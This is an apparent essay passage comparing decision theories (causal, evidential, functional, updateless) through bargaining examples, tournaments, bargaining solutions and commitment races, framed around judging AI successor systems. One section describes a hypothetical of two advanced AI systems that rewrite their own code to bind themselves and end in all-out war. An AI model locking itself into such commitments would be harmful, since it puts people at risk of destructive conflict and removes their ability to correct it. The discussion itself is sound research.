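The envelope problem is fair in one respect, because the predictor considers only what the agent would do in Scenario 1 and ignores how it decides. Even a follower of A would get the million if it chose B's act there. But the predictor is rewarding behaviour in a different dilemma, and Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly set such cases aside.

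That restriction is hard to apply to bargaining, because counterparts often base their offers on how an agent behaves in other situations. A reader in the running example offers a refuser 5 because it would refuse if she demanded 8. Whether this is fair depends on where the dilemma begins and ends, which the payoffs don't determine. If the dilemma is the whole encounter, she is responding to behaviour within it. If the dilemma is only how to answer the offer on the table, she is rewarding the refuser for its behaviour in a situation that never arises, and the example is as unfair as the envelopes.

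A second construction avoids this question. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) lets XDT stand for any decision theory and offers the agent a choice between two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it and nothing if XDT permits it. The agent knows this rule.

- If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
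- If XDT recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty, and a theory that always recommends the transparent box does at least as well as XDT and sometimes better.

The reward depends only on which box the agent takes in this dilemma. Everybody faces boxes with the same contents, so a loser can't complain, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that the winners had better opportunities. Whoever fills the boxes only needs to work out what XDT recommends and doesn't have to predict the agent.

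In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game in which someone punishes anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT agent does. They consider the game intuitively unfair to FDT, and suggest that the proper comparison is with how a CDT agent does when someone punishes acting like a CDT agent. But they had no principled, general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the equivalent problem for another. Without such a method, excluding Skalse's problem rests on intuition.

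Skalse considers two other ways out. The first is that XDT's followers and their rivals may face different problems, because agents who know which theory they follow have different beliefs about how the boxes' contents correlate with their own acts. But then EDT and CDT agents who can foresee their own choices also face different problems in Newcomb's case, since each can infer what the opaque box contains, and Newcomb's problem can no longer be used to compare them. The second is that XDT may be right to recommend the $1,000, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other box. But then a rival who takes the $2,000 is presumably right too, so what is rational depends on the theory one already follows, which doesn't help someone choose between theories.

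*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* offers a different defence, that unfair problems cancel out. A predictor could pay $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, without telling the simulated agent what is really at stake. Anyone can also take a further $1,000. A CDT agent then collects $1,001,000 and an FDT agent $1,000. If a mirror-image predictor pays people who would take one box, these figures swap. Given equal weight, the two problems together add the same amount to each theory's score. The difference between the scores then comes from Newcomb's problem itself, where FDT earns $1,000,000 and CDT earns $1,000.

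The equal weights are questionable because two problems that mirror each other may still differ greatly in how often they occur, just as investors who want tough negotiators may outnumber those who want easygoing partners. The two sides may also disagree about which problems to exclude as unfair, since a CDT agent can object, as Schwarz noted, that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair.

### Failing by one's own estimate

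Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves an impossibility result that doesn't depend on comparing an agent with a rival. He divides the agent into a part that forms beliefs and a part that makes decisions. A decision is "counterfactually bad" if the belief-forming part expects a higher reward given some other decision.

Hoang then imagines that the agent must choose one of *n* closed boxes. A predictor knows everything the believing part knows, so she can work out what probability it assigns to each choice. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/*n* or less. She puts a prize in the first such box and leaves the others empty. The believing part can follow the same reasoning, so it knows where the prize is. But it gives the agent at most a 1/*n* chance of choosing that box, so it expects a bad decision with probability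 at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 90% for ten boxes.

Telling the agent to take the box with the prize would not solve the problem, because if the believing part had expected the agent to take that box, the predictor would have put the prize somewhere else. The proof requires the believing part to be unsure what the agent will do. Hoang thinks this is realistic because a decision system may change slightly between inspection and use.

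Hoang's criterion is the same conditional expectation that EDT uses, but this matters little here because the boxes are already full and a CDT agent would also want the one with the prize. The predictor also responds to the agent's beliefs about itself, which matters more because it makes the problem unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. The result doesn't apply to AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, because its designers assumed that the environment can't exploit such beliefs. A bargainer can't make that assumption if its counterpart has studied its code.

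Hoang concludes that no decision algorithm can guarantee always choosing best by its own estimate. He compares this to the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, which suggest that no single property identifies the good learning algorithms. He proposes looking for desirable properties that only certain families of decision algorithms have. Such properties would give at best a partial standard.

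### The rock that asks for nine dollars

A similar argument works in an ordinary bargaining game. In *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least 1. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they named; otherwise both get nothing. The argument concerns how any given agent plays against a rock with "$9" painted on it.

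If the agent always names $1 against the rock, then by symmetry it averages at most $5 against a copy of itself, while the rock would get $9 against that copy. If the agent sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, it averages less than $1 in that game, while a rock marked "$1" would get $1 every time. Either way, a rock does better than the agent against some opponent.

The post targets logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes FDT and UDT. LDT's defenders replied that an opponent who gives way to rocks but not to thinking agents is responding to how its partner decides, so the first game is unfair. The post's author answered that playing against another follower of one's own theory is a reasonable problem, and that a theory whose followers can't serve as fair opponents is flawed. The second game is harder to dismiss because the rock's demand never changes, so the agent's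 payoff depends only on the number it names.

These two games resemble the choice in the running example. A refuser does badly against counterparts that can't adapt, and a conceder can be exploited by anyone who looks inflexible. In an example from Arbital, an updateless agent gains from looking inflexible. A CDT or EDT agent proposing how to split $10 simulates an updateless responder, finds that it will reject anything below $9, and offers it $9. The outcome is much less clear when two updateless agents meet, according to the article.

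### Tournaments

If no bargainer wins everywhere, one could hold a tournament with a wide mix of problems and see who earns the most overall. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) did this with 10,000 simulated agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A third of the agents always defected, as CDT agents would in this game, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before each game, each player received a signal of the other's type that was correct 90% of the time.

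The FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation, their expected payoff was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. In each generation, Topper copied successful agents, removed unsuccessful ones and changed a few at random. FDT agents took over the population.

FDT also won with six random sets of payoffs, but the result depended on other settings. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile, so they defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. When CDT agents began as about 90% of the population, FDT still took over eventually, but only because random changes kept adding FDT agents. Without those changes, CDT agents remained at about 90%. Topper also assumed that two FDT agents who received the same signal would always make the same choice,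 and included no players who treated FDT agents worse than other agents.

Even a well-run tournament produces results that depend on its designer's choices. The best-known examples are the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both, and many people took it to be a good strategy in general. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from the first tournament along with newer data. They found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and the criterion for winning. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* adds that modellers typically enter a short list of hand-picked strategies.

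When the contestants are decision theories, the weights can determine which one wins. In a tournament with only Newcomb's problem and the predictor who pays people for being two-boxers, FDT wins under the payoffs given earlier if Newcomb's problem makes up more than about 50.03% of the rounds, and CDT wins if it makes up less. In the running example, the designer picks the winner by setting q above or below 0.4.

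The obvious remedy is to use the problems the successor will actually face. That may be feasible for a system that negotiates office leases in one city, and the result would be useful to the system's owner. For the hardest and rarest bargains, there may be no record to sample from, so someone has to choose the weights by judgement. People also disagree about whose estimate of q should count.

### Own share and joint total

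Let the judge know q, and let it be 0.5, so that half of a refuser's deals collapse.

| Policy | Agent's average | Counterparts' average | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceder | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Refuser | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The refuser gets a larger share for itself, but the conceder produces a larger joint total. An agent that switches from conceding to refusing gains half a unit per deal, while its counterparts lose 5.5. The two measures conflict whenever q is above 0.4 and below 1, because the refuser's joint total is 10q and the conceder's is always 10.

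Someone who hires a negotiator normally wants a larger share. A company that supplies the same system to buyers and sellers, or a government concerned with the whole market, may care more about how many deals go through. No decision theory determines which measure to use, so two people who both accept CDT can disagree about whether the refuser bargains better.

To calculate the joint total, we also have to add one party's utility to the other's. This makes sense in the example by stipulation, but in real negotiations there is no agreed way to compare a unit of one side's satisfaction with a unit of the other's.

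### When the counterparts respond

So far q has been held constant, but counterparts have reasons to change. Readers and fixed counterparts do equally well against conceders, but only readers get anything from refusers. If a share r of the agents in a market are refusers, a reader therefore earns 5r more per deal than a fixed counterpart. Suppose studying the agents it meets reduces a counterpart's payoff by half a unit per deal. Studying them is then worthwhile if more than one agent in ten is a refuser.

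If refusers become common, fixed counterparts have a reason to become readers. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the refuser's average rises from 2.5 to 4.5 and the joint total from 5 to 9. If nearly everyone concedes, studying agents takes effort and brings no benefit, so readers disappear and q falls towards zero. A lone refuser in that market would earn almost nothing. Each policy tends to produce the population in which it looks best, so a test against the counterparts the predecessor left behind may favour conceding only because the predecessor conceded.

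If every counterpart eventually adjusts, the refuser averages 5 and the conceder still gets 2, while the joint total is 10 for both (leaving aside the cost of studying agents). Own share and joint total would then no longer conflict, and a judge using either measure could accept the refuser. But many deals may collapse before counterparts adjust, and some counterparts can't adjust, such as a buyer with a legal limit on what it may pay. The size of the change matters too. One new refuser among a million agents won't change q, but a developer who replaces the system handling a third of a market's negotiations may change it considerably. A CDT judge can count these effects, because the counterparts are reacting to deals they have seen or heard about.

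The reaction can also remove an advantage. The $9 rock did well because its opponent took it for a natural object that couldn't do otherwise. According to the post, the same opponent would refuse to give way to a robot built to imitate the rock. One commenter estimated that a developer who replaced an LDT agent with such a robot would average slightly less than $5, not $9.

A commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?* illustrated the same mistake with the game of paper, stone and scissors. A scientist watches an opponent play 100 rounds, counts 35 papers, 32 stones and 33 scissors, and recommends always playing scissors. This works until the opponent notices and switches to stone, which makes the count out of date. Game theorists deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by switching alone. But, as another commenter pointed out, many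 games have several equilibria, and choosing among them is itself a bargaining problem.

### What counts as a fair split

A judge might consider a bargainer's own share too selfish a measure of success and object that the joint total doesn't reflect who gets what. That judge could instead ask which bargainer reaches fair agreements. Economists have proposed precise definitions of a fair agreement, known as bargaining solutions, but these can pick different agreements as fair.

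*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the two best-known bargaining solutions. Each starts from the set of possible agreements and the disagreement point, which is what the parties get if talks fail. John Nash's solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks the efficient agreement at which the parties' gains are in the same ratio as the maximum gains each could get.

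Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 10 units, both get nothing if they fail to agree, and Ben can use at most 5. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to each person's best possible gain, which is 10 for Ann and 5 for Ben, so she gets 6.67 and he gets 3.33.

Each answer follows from a plausible principle. Nash held that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the agreement, so his solution is 5 each with or without the limit on what Ben can use. Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected this principle because Nash's solution can leave one party worse off when new agreements become possible and none are removed. In an example from *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017), Nash's solution first gives both parties 0.7, but after further agreements become possible,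 it gives one party 0.8 and the other 0.65. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution prevents this. No decision theory determines which principle to give up.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) compares the two solutions for agents who can't communicate but must compromise, because each treats its own choice as evidence about what the others choose. It suggests that Nash's solution may be a good focal point, an option that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. That is a reason to expect agents to converge on Nash's solution, and an agent could accept it for that reason even if it doesn't think the solution is fair.

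The disagreement point, which is what the parties get if talks fail, depends partly on which threats they would carry out. A judge may therefore have to take a view on keeping commitments before she can calculate the fair agreement.

Agreement about the fair split also doesn't settle how to rate the policies, because people can still disagree about how much to sacrifice for fairness. In the running example, 5 units each is the obvious fair division. At q = 0.5, the conceder produces average shares of 2 and 8, and the refuser produces 2.5 and 2.5. A judge who wants equal shares, or who looks at whichever side does worse, prefers the refuser. A judge who multiplies the two sides' gains, as Nash did, prefers the conceder, by 16 to 6.25.

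Agents with different ideas of fairness can also fail to reach agreements that both would welcome. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate this with a game in which two players must choose the same option or get nothing. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays them 2 each. If one player insists on the first because it has the larger total, and the other insists on the second because it is better for the worse-off player, both get nothing. Impartial standards still rule out some outcomes. If the options paid 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no impartial standard would favour the second, because it has a smaller total, more inequality and a lower minimum. A successor that held out for the 11 would therefore be bargaining badly by any impartial standard.

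Stastny and colleagues then trained agents separately and paired them in a coin-collecting game, where the arrangement with the largest total payoff favoured one player. Their score is 0 when cooperation fails completely and 1 when the players do as well as possible by at least one of the standards in use. Two agents that both sought the largest total scored 0.82, and two that also penalised inequality scored 0.95. When the first player sought the largest total and the second penalised inequality, the score fell to 0.12. With the roles reversed it was 0.92, so a difference in standards doesn't always prevent cooperation.

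The researchers also built agents that accept either standard and switch when they notice that a partner is following the other one. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making the second player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first player flexible instead raised it to 0.91. But a flexible agent always follows its partner's standard if the partner will accept no other. It completes more deals, often on the other side's terms, so someone judging by the joint total may consider it an improvement even if its owner does not.

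## Judging before or after the information arrives

A judge who knows whom the bargainers will meet and what counts as success still has to choose the point in the bargain from which to evaluate their policies. Because agents learn things as they bargain, a policy that looked best at the start can look like a clear mistake by the end. If a successor is more or less updateless than its predecessor, this choice can determine whether the judge sees an improvement.

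### The same refusal at three moments

When q is 0.5 in the running example, half of the counterparts are readers and half are fixed. What the agent can expect depends on what it knows.

| What the agent knows | Refusing | Conceding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this counterpart | 2.5 | 2 |
| The counterpart is a reader and has not yet predicted the agent | 5 | 2 |
| The counterpart is fixed | 0 | 2 |

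The first row is the average of the other two, so the rows don't contradict each other. A refuser gives up 2 units in half of its deals to gain 3 in the other half. Before the meeting (ex ante), refusing therefore gains the agent 0.5 units per deal on average. After the agent learns that its counterpart is fixed (ex post), refusing loses it 2 units.

Both sides would agree that someone who insures a house that never burns down hasn't made a mistake, because she had to choose without knowing whether it would. The refuser's case differs from this familiar problem of hindsight because it learns about its counterpart while it can still say yes. The two sides disagree about whether the refuser made its real decision when it adopted the policy or is making it now, after the demand has been made.

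### What each side takes for granted

An updateless theorist can argue that refusing is the policy that earns the most. DiGiovanni, in *against dynamic consistency why not*, considers this argument in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Taking one box is the most profitable policy for someone who doesn't yet know what the boxes contain. But the agent can see what they contain, so the argument works only if she should keep judging from a point of view she no longer has. DiGiovanni concludes that the argument begs the question in favour of updatelessness.

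The argument on the other side has the same weakness. A CDT or EDT agent facing a demand for 8 will say that nothing it does now can turn a fixed counterpart into a reader, so it should compare only 0 and 2. An updateless agent agrees that it can't change its counterpart, but denies that an agent should judge its choices only by what they can still affect. Greene observes in *Rationality and Success* (2013) that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the perspective of the present. That requirement is also a premise, though it is so familiar that it is easy to overlook.

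Consistency over time might break the tie. LessWrong introduces UDT as a remedy for desires that conflict over time. For example, a person may be indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks, but strongly prefer the $200 if both dates are a year later. A CDT bargainer has a conflict of this general kind, since it would like to bind itself to refuse but later wants to concede.

But an agent can avoid going back on a plan in two ways. A "resolute" agent sticks to the plan it made. A "sophisticated" agent predicts its own later choices and adopts only plans it will carry out. A sophisticated bargainer expects to concede, plans on getting 2 units, and gets them. It is consistent, but it still averages half a unit less than the refuser. Anyone who objects to that lower average is relying on the first row of the table again.

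### Earlier selves as other people

*Time-slice rationality*, by the philosopher Brian Hedden, defends the view that an agent's earlier self is in effect a different decision-maker. This would explain why the first row has no authority once the demand arrives. On this view, even if a bargainer's earlier self wanted it to refuse, that gives it no more reason to refuse than a neighbour's wish would.

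In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argues for this partly by asking what an agent's options are. He thinks an option must be something she can do and believes she can do, and that her options must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. A hiker who could ford a swollen creek, but doubts it, isn't irrational to look for another crossing. Hedden concludes that an agent's only options are the decisions she can make now. A series of acts over time is not an option, so he considers it a category mistake to call the series irrational, even if a different series would have left her better off.

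Hedden illustrates this with Derek Parfit's example of a left-wing Russian nobleman, aged 20, who knows he will be right-wing by the time he inherits $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that gives $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At 60, he will want to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both. If he can't bind his later self, he makes both anyway. Hedden compares the two selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who both end up worse off although neither is irrational. If the young man can bind his later self, and knows it, he should decide to make only the first gift.

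A bargainer that concedes is easier to defend than the nobleman. The nobleman dislikes the double gift at every age, whereas the bargainer prefers conceding once it knows its counterpart is fixed, so conceding is a loss only from the point of view it had before it knew this.

DiGiovanni uses the time-slice view to argue against updatelessness and answers several objections. One is that an earlier self can decide for a later one just by forming an intention. He replies that an intention to take one box does not oblige the later self, just as endorsing a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it. He grants that resolving to go to the gym often works, but mostly because the later self comes to find going less unpleasant than giving up. He finds it hard to imagine standing before two open boxes and feeling worse about taking both than about taking one.

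The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises another objection, using the case of a stranded hitchhiker whom a driver will rescue only if he will pay in the city. Carlsmith asks why the hitchhiker, if he would happily arrange for a bomb to blow off his arm unless he paid, shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni responds by imagining that the hitchhiker's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, finds him safe in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless. The driver demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, and on the time-slice view the rescued hitchhiker is in the same position.

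DiGiovanni grants that it may be wise to convince oneself of updatelessness in advance. He worries that people may think they have made commitments when they have only formed intentions. In the running example, an agent with only an intention to refuse could suffer the refuser's losses without getting its gains, because readers would demand 8 if they foresaw that it might give in.

Several philosophers have argued that rationality includes norms that apply across time. Podgorski (2016) holds that such norms can govern mental processes, and Hedden has replied that any such norms could derive from more basic ones about single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a norm of filling in the details of one's partial plans. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) argues that compelling norms about how beliefs should change conflict with the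 popular doctrine that people should always proportion their beliefs to the evidence.

These arguments could all succeed without supporting updatelessness. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, separates two claims in Hedden's view. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second is that beliefs about one's own attitudes at other times matter only in the way beliefs about other people's attitudes do. The proposed norms mainly challenge the first. A bargainer could revise its beliefs properly, fill in its plans and still concede when it learns that its counterpart is fixed. To rule that out, an updateless theorist has to show that the agent should act on its earlier beliefs even after replacing them.

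A predecessor and its successor may really be two systems, so comparing them to separate people is almost literal. But Hedden makes an exception for agents who can bind themselves. A developer who can build a successor that reliably refuses is like a nobleman who can bind his later self, so she may have good reason to build it even on the time-slice view.

### Whose expectations count

A judge who evaluates policies ex ante still needs a prior, the probabilities an agent starts from, and the two systems may not share one. A predecessor that believes q is 0.6 favors refusing, because it expects an average of 3 units from refusing and 2 from conceding. A successor that believes q is 0.3 expects only 1.5 from refusing, so it prefers to concede. Both may be following UDT exactly. An observer might wrongly conclude that the successor has become less updateless, when it concedes only because it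 is less optimistic about its counterparts.

How the successor arrived at the lower figure also matters. Suppose the predecessor's 0.6 was an average: it thought q was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, and that a long record of deals would show which. Refusing in the first case and conceding in the second would earn it 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.25 on average, more than the 3 it would get by always refusing. By its own prior, the predecessor should therefore welcome a successor that concedes after studying the record, as long as counterparts can't tamper with the record or exploit the change. This reasoning doesn't apply to a successor that merely started out more pessimistic.

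The predecessor's prior also reflects earlier learning, so it isn't obvious why a judge should stop there rather than go further back. One suggestion is that an agent should ask what it would have committed to if it had thought about this kind of situation beforehand with its present intelligence. But it is hard to say what "present intelligence" includes. An imagined earlier self that knows everything the agent knows now, including that this counterpart is fixed, will commit to conceding, while one that knows too little will make commitments that the agent can now see are foolish.

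For some questions, there was no earlier self who could have judged before the information arrived. DiGiovanni points out that nobody was ever in a position to wonder whether they would come to exist, yet people have used updatelessness to defend views about what to infer from one's own existence.

### Racing to commit

So far the counterparts have been fixed by assumption, but a counterpart can have good reason to make itself fixed. Game theorists study this with Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. *Elements of Game Theory* gives typical payoffs, shown here with the row driver's first.

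| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Swerving is the cautious choice because it guarantees a payoff of at least 2. But as *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) explains, a driver who convinces the other that she is committed to going straight will win at his expense. He can't avoid this by refusing to play, since that amounts to swerving.

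Suppose a driver can lock her steering wheel before she knows what the other driver has done. Let c be the probability that he has already locked his. If he hasn't, he will see that hers is locked and swerve. Suppose too that if neither driver locks the wheel, both swerve. Her expected payoffs are:

Lock the wheel: 4 × (1 − c) + 1 × c = 4 − 3c

Wait and respond: 3 × (1 − c) + 2 × c = 3 − c

Locking the wheel is better whenever c is below 0.5. If both drivers think the other is probably still flexible, both lock their wheels and get 1, the worst payoff in the table.

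Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts are prone to commitment races. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. An agent that works out what its counterpart has committed to, perhaps just by thinking hard, has in effect moved second, regardless of clock time. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought very much, and becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once.

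Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and become locked in all-out war. Two reasonable standards can easily clash, as the previous section's example of Ann and Ben shows. If Ann insists on her 6.67 units under one solution and Ben insists on his 5 under the other, they demand 11.67 units in total when there are only 10 to divide.

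Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not see this coming, because the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough. He answers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people by arguing that an AI system could bind itself just by altering its code, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, but he recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and says he is glad that he couldn't actually bind himself.

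The order of commitments matters in larger games too. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a game in which one of three players commits first to a conditional threat and leaves the other two worse off. If the third player had been able to commit first, it could have nullified the threat.

Some commitments make conflict less likely. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) discusses games in which players make commitments before they act. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can commit to cooperating on condition that the other does too, which makes mutual cooperation stable. Similarly, each driver in Chicken could commit to swerving if the other makes the same commitment, and to going straight otherwise. This helps only if the drivers can negotiate before either has locked the steering wheel.

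*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. The post argues that an agent doesn't need to hurry, because it can think for as long as it likes provided it finishes its commitment before simulating its counterpart. The agent can also choose a commitment that limits the damage from a small clash.

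Suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie without looking at the other's demand. They start with half each. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, and then half a percentage point more for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each round of destruction increases the shortfall, but the process settles at 47% each. The second penalty deters greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope that the other would give in, and be no worse off if it was wrong. Larger clashes lead to much greater losses. If both agents demanded 60%, each would end up with 20%.

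Within days, the post's author found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment, yielding to any counterpart that became immovable before it could have known about the exception. The exception seems to have no downside, since it can't have encouraged those counterparts to become immovable. But if agents add it, becoming immovable without thinking wins again.

A commenter suggested a different reason why races might end fairly. Refusing an immovable counterpart punishes its earlier decision to become immovable, and if bargainers often made that decision, others would learn to refuse anyone who looked immovable. This only works if the earlier decision-maker can anticipate the refusal, even when that decision-maker is much simpler than the agent refusing. The author first thought this was impossible and later thought it might be possible, but remained unsure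 whether races end fairly.

### Learning against strategic advantage

Commitment races are one form of a general trade-off. When an agent lets its behaviour depend more on what it learns, it can adapt better to its situation, but other agents can also gain more by influencing what it learns.

The running example can show both effects. Let q be 0.5 again, and suppose the agent hears a rumour about each counterpart's type that is right 80% of the time. The agent could refuse if it hears "reader" and concede if it hears "fixed". Readers know what the agent has heard, so they offer 5 when it would refuse and demand 8 when it would concede.

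Against readers: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4

Against fixed counterparts: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

The average is 3, compared with 2.5 for always refusing. But suppose some readers can plant a false rumour that they are fixed, then demand 8 and get it. If more than about 42% of readers can do this, the agent would do better to ignore rumours and always refuse.

An updateless agent is free to learn whatever it likes, though its defenders sometimes complain that critics portray updatelessness as a fear of information. The agent will use a rumour if doing so looked best from its prior. In the example, whether it should do so depends on how many readers can plant false rumours, which it must estimate in advance from that prior. Which information an agent should use therefore depends on its prior beliefs, and agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

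An agent can't avoid the choice between being exploitable and being updateless by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can still exploit the agent. Otherwise, the agent is being updateless about that information.

A bad prior can therefore be hard to escape. Suppose a driver in Chicken thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other driver has locked his wheel. She expects a payoff of 3.4 from locking hers and 2.8 from waiting, so she locks it. If the chance is really 90% because most drivers reason as she does, locking gives her 1.3 on average, and waiting would have given her 2.1. Thinking about how other drivers reason might have corrected her estimate. But she might also have learned that this driver was committed, and then felt pressure to swerve. Her prior is "trapped", meaning that acting on it keeps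 her from learning that it is wrong.

She could try to study how drivers behave in general while avoiding any conclusion about the one in front of her. That may often work, since many subjects are probably safe to think about and an agent may recognise them before it gets caught in a race. But the agent has to judge which subjects are safe before exploring them, and becoming more intelligent may not make this much easier, because its counterparts are becoming more intelligent too.

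Some people propose that an agent should always act on what it calculates but can still be updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The drawback appears in a version of the counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin toss with the trillionth digit of pi, paying out if the digit is odd and charging if it is even. Before calculating the digit, an agent would want to be the kind that pays, but if it acts on its calculations, it will refuse once it finds that the digit is even. It may also be vulnerable to counterparts that don't follow the same rule, since they can commit first and rely on it to work out what they have done.

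Another proposal is to make early commitments unprofitable. A driver who finds that the other has locked his wheel could still go straight with some probability x. The locked driver then gets 4 − 3x on average. If x is above one third, this is less than the 3 he could have had by cooperating. At x = 0.4, he gets 2.8, and she gets 1.6 instead of the 2 she would get by swerving. If other drivers can foresee this response, they have a reason not to lock their wheels. But by the time she has to carry it out, his wheel is already locked, and she can only lose by going straight. A driver who thinks she should do it anyway already accepts the updateless theorist's premise. And if he never considered how she would respond, her response adds to the risk of a crash without having deterred him.

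It isn't clear whether updateless agents or agents that update would do better over many encounters. An updateless commitment resembles a large bet on one's prior, and gamblers who always maximise their expected winnings tend to go broke sooner than those who bet more cautiously. Agents that update avoid the worst losses, but others may exploit them and gradually take what they have.

In a simple formal account of this choice, an agent updates on a piece of information if it would have acted differently had the information been different. An updateless commitment is a list of the pieces of information on which the agent won't update. An agent with an empty list responds to everything, and one with a complete list does the same thing whatever happens. With three pieces of information, there are eight possible lists. A real agent can't list all the facts it might learn, so it has to commit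 to a rule for deciding which ones to update on. It will only partly know how that rule behaves, and investigating the rule would itself give the agent new information.

One commitment is more updateless than another if it ignores everything the other ignores and something more. Many pairs of commitments can't be ranked this way. Suppose one successor ignores whether its present counterpart is fixed but responds to evidence about how common readers are, and a second does the reverse. Each is more updateless than a predecessor that responded to both, but neither is more updateless than the other. If their records suggest that readers are common, the first will reject a demand from a counterpart it knows to be fixed, and the second will accept the same demand.

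## Asking whether the predecessor or the successor approves of the change

If no moment of evaluation is neutral, a judge might ask the agents themselves. A change would then count as an improvement if the predecessor would choose it, or if the successor would not undo it. The judge would not have to impose an outside theory on either agent.

One example is a shift towards commitment-keeping, in which a predecessor has to build a successor for a single deal. It can build a conceder, or a refuser that announces it will reject any demand for 8 and then keeps its word. Half of the possible counterparts are readers (q = 0.5), and readers predict accurately. The table shows which successor each of three judges would build, where each judge represents a predecessor that follows the named theory.

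| When the judge chooses | Causal judge | Evidential judge | Updateless judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers have yet to predict which successor it builds | refuser | refuser | refuser |
| Readers have already predicted this | conceder | refuser | refuser |
| The judge knows that the counterpart is fixed | conceder | conceder | refuser |

### How the judges reach their answers

If a refuser is built before the readers make their predictions, building it causes them to offer 5. The causal judge therefore expects the usual averages for this q, 2.5 from a refuser and 2 from a conceder. The evidential judge expects the same averages, because building a refuser is strong evidence that readers will predict one. The updateless judge also expects these averages.

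Suppose the readers have already predicted which successor the judge will build, perhaps by studying its code. The judge doesn't know what they predicted or whether its own counterpart is a reader. Let p be the causal judge's probability that they predicted a refuser. Readers who predicted a refuser will offer 5, which a conceder would also accept.

Refuser: 0.5 × 5p + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5p

Conceder: 0.5 × (5p + 2(1 − p)) + 0.5 × 2 = 2 + 1.5p

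The conceder is ahead by 2 − p, which is at least 1 for any p, so the causal judge builds a conceder. The evidential judge conditions p on its choice, so p is 1 if it builds a refuser and 0 if it builds a conceder. This gives the earlier figures of 2.5 for the refuser and 2 for the conceder, so it builds a refuser. The updateless judge also builds a refuser, because it treats the prediction as depending on its policy.

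However, the evidential judge would change its answer if it learned what the readers had predicted. If they had predicted a refuser, it would expect 3.5 from a conceder and 2.5 from a refuser. If they had predicted a conceder, it would expect 2 from a conceder and 0 from a refuser. Either way it would build the conceder, and readers who foresaw this would demand 8. It should therefore pay up to half a unit not to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about EDT agents, which would pay for a blindfold in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

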